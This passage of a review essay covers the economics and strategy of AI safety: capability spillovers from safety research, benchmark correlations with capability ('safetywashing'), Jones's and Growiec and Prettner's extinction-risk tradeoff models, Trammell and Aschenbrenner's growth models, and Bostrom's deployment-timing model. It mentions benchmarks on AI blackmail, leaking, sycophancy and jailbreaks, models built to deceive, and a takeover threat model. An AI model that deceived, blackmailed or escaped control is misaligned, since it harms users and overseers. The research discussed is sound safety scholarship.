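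Common Decency is hard to reject outright. It requires us to form an expectation, and the paper acknowledges that a sceptic might refuse to assign probabilities to events like these. But that sceptic would also give up the usual expected-value case for safety work.

### Capability spillovers

Safety research can also bring dangerous systems closer by making AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, once a safety topic. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it also makes models more likely to respond helpfully. They examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found that 39 percent were about making better use of human feedback and none were about controlling AI systems that their developers don't trust. They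 expect companies to favour safety research that improves their products, and note that companies may keep such research unpublished to deny it to competitors.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies. A perfectly obedient system would still pose that danger, so he thinks the harm from faster progress could easily outweigh the benefit of alignment work.

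Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging research by how it affects the balance between safety and capability. Suppose one method makes a model better at detecting unusual inputs without changing its other abilities. Another improves detection only by making the whole model more capable. Both raise the safety score, but only the first clearly makes the model safer than ordinary progress would. They therefore ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. They also want work on truthfulness to focus on honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), because making a model more accurate is ordinary capability research.

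Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. The second point slightly weakens their own worry that safety research can advance capabilities, because if others would soon make the same advance, the research brings it forward by only a short time.

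We also can't use a ratio of safety to capability to determine whether risk falls, because its two parts have different units. A better comparison counts the months of preparation lost. Suppose a project cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but brings a dangerous system forward by three months, and other safety work would have cut the probability by 0.2 points in each of those months. The lost work would have cut the probability by 0.6 points, so the project still lowers it by 0.4 points overall. If the project brought the system forward by more than five months, it would raise the probability. The net benefit is smaller if the spillover also uses up compute that safety researchers could have had.

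### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. They ran 27 base models and 26 chat models through a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination of test scores that varies most from model to model. This score captured 71 percent of the variation among chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

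They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A selection of the results for chat models follows, with higher scores always meaning safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
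| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing". Whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend as much on the metric as on the topic. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another calibration measure had a correlation of 0.20.

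These correlations show that more capable models score higher, but not whether safety research made them more capable, so they don't measure spillovers. They are more relevant to the marginal benefit of safety work. If a property improves as models grow, work on it speeds up an improvement that would have happened anyway. The case for extra work is stronger where greater capability makes a problem worse, as with sycophancy and hazardous knowledge.

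Later research supports the broad distinction but gives less stable numbers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents that carry out tasks with tools. The models' knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. In an expanded sample of up to 41 models, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, changes that were within statistical uncertainty. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks was strong among seven models but vanished among 18. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are also a small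 sample, so their moderate correlations may not hold for newer systems.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. Benchmarks may also miss the severity of failures, which matters most in the climbing argument. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore severity. A model that fails half as often but ten times as badly would look safer on such a test.

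### Offsetting behaviour

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a company that trusts its AI agent may let it work for hours without review. This offsetting behaviour can continue long after the decision to deploy. If safety work halves the danger of each use and people respond with 40 percent more use, total risk falls by 30 percent instead of 50, and it would rise only if use more than doubled.

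Offsetting a safety gain by using AI more isn't necessarily a mistake, because the extra use has benefits too. It is most harmful when people overestimate their protection or when others bear the risk. Suppose safety work cuts the danger of each use by 10 percent, but users believe the danger has halved and double their use. Total risk then rises by 80 percent.

Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the related worry that safety work will create a false perception of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. In 2022 they thought this was mainly a future problem, because many companies had no safety research team and so had little to be falsely reassured by. The spread of safety frameworks makes the worry more relevant now, but the size of the effect in AI is still unknown. Safety work could also have the opposite effect if tests uncover failures that make users more careful.

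### The most and least exposed work

These objections apply most strongly to work that makes AI more pleasant and reliable in ordinary use. Training on human feedback is the clearest example, because it makes a product more useful and removes everyday failures that might have delayed its release, but may leave rare and severe failures in place. The objections apply to methods for controlling untrusted systems for a different reason. These methods need not make a model more capable, but they are meant to let developers use models that would otherwise be too dangerous.

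Slowing development is the least likely to backfire, since it adds neither capability nor a reason to deploy. Unlearning, which removes a model's dangerous knowledge, does little to advance capabilities, though it could still make a release more likely. Defences developed outside the AI companies are also less likely to backfire. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to developing antivirals against a virus that an AI might spread, as long as such measures don't encourage faster AI development. Researchers can also build small models designed to deceive and test whether safety techniques work on them. If a technique fails, developers have a reason to wait. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper of this kind among the 80 and doubt that companies will have much more incentive to do this research in future, so outside funding may make more difference there.

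A safety evaluation lowers risk if a bad result stops a release, but if the company would release the model regardless, a good result only adds reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that many measures in companies' frameworks are voluntary, and that developers lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

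## Economic growth weighed against the risk of extinction

How much risk of extinction is acceptable depends partly on what people get in return. Economists have studied this tradeoff with models in which AI makes everyone richer but might also kill everyone. The best-known model is in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in a journal in 2024).

### When to turn the AI off

In Jones's first model, each year of running AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. Once the AI is turned off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. Growth of 10 percent is five times the US average of the past 150 years, and Jones chose it to be generous about AI's benefits. He calls his risk figures "completely made up".

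Let g be the growth rate, h the hazard rate and 1 today's consumption. Society survives with probability e^(−hT), and consumption rises to c = e^(gT). Jones simplifies by having all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as zero, society should choose T to maximize

e^(−hT) × u(c)

One more year of AI adds gc to consumption. Each unit of that is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The same year brings a probability h of losing u(c). Society should therefore stop when

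h × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by h × c × u′(c) gives Jones's stopping rule:

v = g/h, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If growth (g) is 10 percent and the risk of extinction (h) is 1 percent, g/h is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

Jones estimates that v is about 6 in the United States today. He starts from a value of a statistical life of around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. That is about six times average annual consumption, which is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and an additional dollar does less for them.

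The rule does not include population size or the discount rate because each changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion when everything happens at once.

### Forty years or four and a half

How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, θ. Jones uses the standard formula from the first section and adds a constant, so that life is better than death and v equals 6 today. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the value of a year of life is

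v = 6 + ln c

It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means that consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. At θ = 2 the formula becomes

v = 7c − 1

This reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a rise in consumption of only 57 percent. The AI runs for 4.5 years and the probability of extinction is about 4 percent. These calculations agree with Jones's published results:

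| Curvature of utility (θ) | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Years of AI | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/h falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never turn the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. The cutoff is 10/6, or about 1.67 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for less than seven years. Raising the annual risk from 1 to 1.67 percent therefore changes the recommendation from four decades of AI to none, and no forecaster could reliably tell those two risks apart.

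Logarithmic utility also gives strange results when growth is faster. At 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, a planner would run the AI for 80 years, until consumption had grown about 26 billion-fold, and accept a 55 percent chance of extinction. With θ = 2, the same planner would stop after five years. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which they say most empirical estimates support.

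Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much extinction risk to accept. At θ = 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the US average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, and the richer person would accept less than 0.8 percent. The model assumes that the growth reaches the poor.

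### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the choice of how long to run AI with a single choice between adopting it permanently and never adopting it. Adopting AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk at which adoption is still worthwhile.

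The case of θ = 2 shows why more consumption justifies so little risk of extinction. A year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, so it is never worth more than 7. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, net of births, and mortality adds another 1 percent. Even infinite consumption would make the future worth only 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth already makes it worth 325, and AI that delivers 10 percent growth raises that to about 342. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. If AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, the limit would still be only 7.1 percent.

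Lower mortality raises the maximum value of the future. If AI halves the death rate to 0.5 percent a year, a future at maximum utility is worth 7/0.015, or about 467. Together with 10 percent growth, this raises the acceptable risk to 29 percent. Most of that risk would be acceptable even without higher consumption, because lowering the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent makes the future a third more valuable, which would by itself justify a risk of 25 percent.

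| Curvature of utility (θ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's phrase, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both concern whether people are alive, so diminishing returns to consumption don't shrink the benefit of longer lives. Houlden makes the same point about population. If AI increases the population by n a year while it runs, the stopping rule in Jones's first model becomes

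v = g/(h − n)

Population growth of 0.5 percent a year offsets half of a 1 percent extinction risk. At θ = 2, the AI then runs for 11 years instead of 4.5.

Putting more weight on the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the infinite-consumption case with θ = 2, cutting Jones's discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys more value. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He also gives an example in which the same number of people are instead born each year but live twice as long. The population then doubles only once, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

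These figures depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that people who turn AI down never get the longer lives later or by another route, so we can't use the model to judge whether life extension is a reason to deploy early. The second is that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence, and rejecting it would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to a danger that strikes everyone at once.

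### Growth without AI and a pause for safety

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the AI is turned off, so society has to choose between dangerous growth and stagnation. Houlden lets consumption keep growing at 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the danger over time. The largest resulting change is in a case where the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, it becomes best not to run the AI at all.

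A formula for logarithmic utility shows why. If consumption grows at g₀ without AI and δ is the discount rate, the planner should stop when

v = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/δ

The benefit of AI is now only the growth beyond what society would have had anyway. The last term appears because extinction would also destroy that future baseline growth. With g₀ at 2 percent, a discount rate δ of 4 percent and Jones's other numbers, the stopping value falls from 10 to 7.5, so the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 40. Unlike in Jones's first model, the result also depends on the planner's patience. At a discount rate of 2 percent the planner runs the AI for ten years, and at 1 percent never turns it on.

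Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work before deployment. In this scenario, AI brings 30 percent growth, and the pause cuts its yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improves welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future, while some losses are around 0.4 percent. Houlden cautions against taking the numbers literally.

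He then asks how long the best pause would be if risk fell by 10 or 20 percent with each year of waiting. He originally found that waiting was worthwhile only when risk fell quickly and the planner had either low curvature or a low discount rate. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had produced some of these results. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so the original results understate the case for a pause in at least some of the cases he tried.

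### When a planner would not build transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Their route to catastrophe has four uncertain steps:

- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁.
- It takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂.
- Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, with probability p₃.
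- If its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them, with probability p₄.

The probability of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner don't claim to know the real probabilities. They ask how high a risk a planner acting for humanity should accept.

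The model adds up the utility of consumption over all future years, discounts it and counts extinction as zero. Consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and at between 5 and 40 percent with one. The model ties the fastest growth to a takeover on the expectation that human decision-making would slow the economy down. If people could keep control and still get most of the growth, a planner would have much less reason to accept the danger.

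With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts a probability of immediate extinction of at most 45 percent at θ = 1, 0.28 percent at θ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at θ = 2. The paper's text gives 0.0028 percent for θ = 1.5, which appears to be a slip, since the table lists a probability of 0.0028. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner accepts AI only if extinction is at least 42, 196 or 379 years away, respectively.

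In several cases, the planner would rather not build transformative AI at all:

- At θ = 2, the planner rejects AI with a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction, even if nothing could go wrong later.
- At θ = 1.5 or 2, the planner rejects AI if the extinction hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, unless the effect is almost zero.
- At θ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the planner rejects any AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually, however distant the date. Ordinary growth already has infinite value in this case, so any future that ends is worse.

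Summing utility over an infinite future can also favour developing AI. At θ = 0.7 and a 3 percent discount rate, AI that brings 30 percent growth has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty. These results depend more on adding up unbounded utility over endless time than on AI itself.

The tolerances at higher curvature are tiny because Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at subsistence level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life extraordinarily valuable. Jones instead chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The last two columns below show the value of life that Growiec and Prettner's results imply, and the risk the planner would accept if that value were 6. Both columns follow from their formulas but don't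 appear in their paper.

| Curvature of utility (θ) | Highest acceptable risk in the paper | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Few people would give up close to 430 years of consumption for one more year of life, so Jones's calibration is easier to defend. Under that calibration, higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the acceptable risk falls only to 8 percent, rather than to one in 90,000. The planner's refusals at high curvature in Growiec and Prettner's results therefore depend heavily on how they scale utility. Their case for spending on safety depends much less on that scaling, because a planner who accepts an 8 percent risk would still pay a great deal to remove it.

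### If standing still is also dangerous

Jones compares risky AI with a world without AI that faces no extinction risk, as do Growiec and Prettner. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous even if technology stopped advancing, and new technology might make them less dangerous.

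In Jones's second model, the highest acceptable AI risk was 4.9 percent with θ = 2, 10 percent growth and no change in mortality. Adding a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes raises that limit to only 5.0 percent if AI leaves the danger unchanged, but to 9.6 percent if AI removes it. Background danger therefore strengthens the case for AI only to the extent that AI would reduce it.

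Trammell and Aschenbrenner study technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilization passes through each level once, so doubling the speed of progress halves both the time spent at each level and the cumulative hazard.

Imagine that civilization has 20 years left at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, followed by 50 years at 1 percent, after which it is safe:

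| | Current speed | Twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Years at 0.1% | 20 | 10 |
| Years at 1% | 50 | 25 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the next 20 years | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever | 41% | 23% |

Faster progress brings the dangerous period closer, so it raises the risk over the next two decades even though it lowers the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the near future can therefore justify slowing down, while concern for the distant future is a reason to speed up. This reverses the usual view, which links concern for the distant future with caution.

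If the danger never ends, catastrophe is certain whether technology advances quickly or slowly, so a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Stopping permanently would not prevent catastrophe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly danger might have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

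### Richer societies buy more safety

The simplest model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's next model does, because a planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate. In this model, new technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous, and the planner may care little about the distant future.

The planner's choice follows from a comparison at the margin. Suppose giving up 1 percent of consumption cuts the hazard rate by β percent. The sacrifice costs less as people get richer, and the benefit depends on V, the value of everything that would be lost in a catastrophe. Equating the two gives the hazard rate that the planner accepts:

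h = c^(1−θ) / (βV)

At θ = 2, doubling consumption halves the acceptable hazard even if V stays the same. In practice V rises too, because people have a better future to protect, and this lowers the acceptable hazard further. Expected growth also raises V now, so the planner spends more on safety before the growth arrives.

While a society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and danger rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts spending on safety and danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one economists have described for pollution. The curve gives an economic explanation for the "time of perils".

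The total remaining risk depends on how quickly the hazard falls. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, θ is 2, V stays constant and consumption grows at 2 percent a year, the hazard falls by about 2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, so the probability of catastrophe is about 5 percent. With 4 percent growth, that probability would be about 2.5 percent.

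Thorstad considered an earlier version of this model the best argument for a time of perils. But according to the forum post *Summary*, which covers *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when new technology is more likely to cause the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current version answers this objection, because danger now depends directly on the level of technology. The current version still requires a government that can turn willingness to pay into effective safety measures.

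### When faster growth raises risk

Safety may depend more on how much time has passed than on wealth or technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy gets steadily better at containing danger on a fixed schedule. If technology grows slowly, the cumulative hazard stays finite, but if it grows fast enough, policy never catches up and catastrophe becomes certain. AI safety research would resemble this example if it needed years of experiments that money and better technology couldn't speed up.

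Faster growth can also raise transition risk. In their 2025 presentation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to s^ζ, where s is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) measures how sharply danger rises with speed. Since the time needed to cover a given stretch of technology is proportional to 1/s, the cumulative hazard along it is proportional to

s^ζ × 1/s = s^(ζ−1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because the number of dangerous experiments is fixed and each carries the same risk whether it happens this year or next. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, so faster progress raises the total risk. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard. Stopping altogether, however, avoids transition risk, since the later experiments never take place.

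Most technologies probably pose both state risk and transition risk. The table below assumes that ζ is 2 and that danger ends once technology has advanced by a fixed amount. Both columns have a cumulative hazard of 0.5 at today's speed. Transition risk makes up four fifths of that hazard in one column and one fifth in the other, and state risk makes up the rest.

| Speed, relative to today's | Chance of catastrophe, mostly transition risk | Chance of catastrophe, mostly state risk |
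|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 39% | 80% |
| One half | 33% | 57% |
| Same | 39% | 39% |
| Double | 57% | 33% |
| Four times | 80% | 39% |

In both columns the safest speed is above zero, because state risk grows without limit as progress slows to a halt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is positive as long as there is any state risk. They add in their latest abstract that this rate "may easily be high". But it can still be lower than today's rate, as in the column where transition risk dominates and halving the speed of progress would make humanity safer.

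An optimal planner would partly offset transition risk by spending more on safety when growth speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore find that acceleration can lower risk even when ζ is above 1. They conclude that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself is dangerous enough. Many people who worry about AI believe both conditions hold.

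### From technology in general to AI

The newsletter post *AI acceleration* applies the result to AI. It calls acceleration the solution to AI risk and cites the argument that concern for long-term survival should usually favour faster technology. But the argument holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. Similarly, slowing frontier AI while medicine and AI safety research continue is very different from stagnation.

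AI also seems to pose more transition risk than many other technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of transition risk include building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. Moving faster does not by itself reduce that kind of risk, and it increases the risk if companies train several poorly understood systems at once. The argument that moving faster shortens the time spent at a dangerous level applies better to AI systems already in use, and only if their successors are safer.

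The wealth effect may be too slow to help. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper, asked why the paper's graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. Five years of 2 percent growth make people about 10 percent richer. At θ = 2 and with V constant, the danger a planner would accept then falls by only about 10 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, five years would make people 4.5 times as rich and cut the acceptable danger by more than three quarters, but the wealth would have to arrive before the most dangerous systems did.

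Hurrying through the dangerous period may also be a poor plan if the risk peaks high enough. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises this objection with AI in mind, and adds that people concerned about extinction mostly try to increase the share of resources that goes to safety rather than slow growth.

The general result does apply to AI in one respect, because slowing AI down would postpone any protection it could offer against other dangers. If those dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction and advanced AI would eliminate it, a five-year delay would have to cut the extinction risk from AI by more than about half a percentage point to make humanity safer overall.

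## How long to wait before deploying advanced AI

Developers who can build an advanced AI system can deploy it at once or keep working on its safety. Waiting makes the system less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also prolongs dangers that the system might have ended, such as engineered pandemics and old age. Researchers use timing models to estimate when the benefits of more safety work no longer justify further delay. The resulting delays range from a few weeks to several decades, mainly because the models include different losses from waiting.

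### One extinction risk against another

The simplest of these models comes from Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites as earlier work on the question. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly hazard, h, of extinction from causes other than AI. It can deploy a superintelligent system at any time. The system causes human extinction with probability p and otherwise makes humanity permanently safe. The only aim is to maximize the chance of reaching that safe state.

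To get there by deploying at time t, humanity has to survive until t and then survive the deployment. The chance of success is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Suppose safety work makes p fall at a constant proportional rate, r. Over a short wait, the chance of a safe deployment rises at a rate of rp a year. Meanwhile humanity loses a share h of the chance it already had, 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

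rp = h(1 − p), which gives p* = h/(h + r)

Here p* is the level of risk from advanced AI at which humanity should deploy it. If safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent a year and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, p* is about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, humanity should wait about 29 years.

A government that fears for its own survival would deploy sooner. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and expects the AI to remove that danger, it would do best to deploy once the AI's risk falls to almost 9 percent, after about eight years. That is far too early for humanity as a whole. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent could make matters worse, because the risk would then be low enough for this government to deploy at once.

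In the model, deploying eventually is better than never deploying as long as h stays above zero, however dangerous the system is. If safety progress stopped with the risk from deployment at 90 percent, humanity should deploy immediately, because a constant hazard from other dangers would eventually make extinction certain, and a 10 percent chance of safety is better than none. This reasoning fails if humanity can reduce those other dangers without superintelligence, as richer societies do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

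### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom evaluates launch dates by the years of life remaining to people alive today, rather than by humanity's chance of survival. He takes the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work. He models a catastrophe as everyone dying at the moment of launch.

He starts with the choice between now and never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability of catastrophe, launching raises life expectancy when

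(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom's comparison shows only that life expectancy would rise despite a 97 percent risk. He doesn't conclude that this risk is acceptable, and he has told critics that it could be highly misleading to say so. The comparison doesn't account for who gains and who loses, gives a person's thousandth additional year the same value as the first, and leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk is lower.

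### The best launch date

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. In Bostrom's model these are 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and 1/1,400, or 0.07 percent. The probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). A person's life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest when the risk has fallen to

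p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The time needed to get there is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the risk is already low enough that it is best to launch at once. Since m₁ is tiny, the formula for p* is almost the same as Binder's, with the death rate of individuals in place of humanity's extinction hazard. At 2.5 percent a year, the death rate is 25 times the extinction hazard in the earlier example, so people who count only their own years should want to launch sooner.

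If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the rate r is −ln(0.8), or 0.223. The launch should then come when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.248, or 9.8 percent, which takes 3.2 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of being alive at the launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 1,120 years |
| 3.2 | 92% | 9.8% | 1,169 years |
| 10 | 78% | 2.1% | 1,076 years |
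| 20 | 61% | 0.2% | 863 years |

Waiting 3.2 years adds 49 years to life expectancy. Waiting about eight years is no better than launching immediately, because too many people die in the meantime.

The initial risk, p₀, affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept at launch, because it does not appear in the formula for p*. If risk falls by 20 percent a year, someone who estimates today's risk at 50 percent should wait 7.3 years and someone who estimates it at 80 percent should wait 9.4, but both should launch when the risk reaches 9.8 percent. If the risk is already below that level, they should launch immediately.

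That level depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk. The 20 percent row below follows from the formula, and the waits in the other rows are Bostrom's.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
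| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress removes most of the danger after a short wait, while slow progress reduces it too little to justify the deaths that would occur during a delay. The longest waits are for high initial risks that fall slowly but steadily. For an initial risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but this appears to be a slip, since his formula gives 31 years.

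A more important problem is the constant death rate. At 2.5 percent a year, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, because most people are young and death rates rise with age. So the model overstates deaths during a short wait about threefold. Using the real death rate lengthens the best wait in the worked example from 3.2 years to 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch to 3 percent. The true best wait is somewhat shorter than 8.4 years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. For consistency, the calculations that follow keep Bostrom's death rate, so they also understate how long to wait.

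### Discounting, quality of life and curvature

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table shows what his formulas imply for the worked example.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 8.7% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 1.5 years | 14% |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | 4 months | 19% |
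| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, curvature of 0.26 | 2.7 years | 11% |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the basic model because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add far more than the value of the next few decades. In extreme cases, the results stop making sense for a model about people alive today. With a 3 percent discount rate and a 95 percent risk that falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 784 years, which in practice means never launching, since nobody alive today would be there to benefit.

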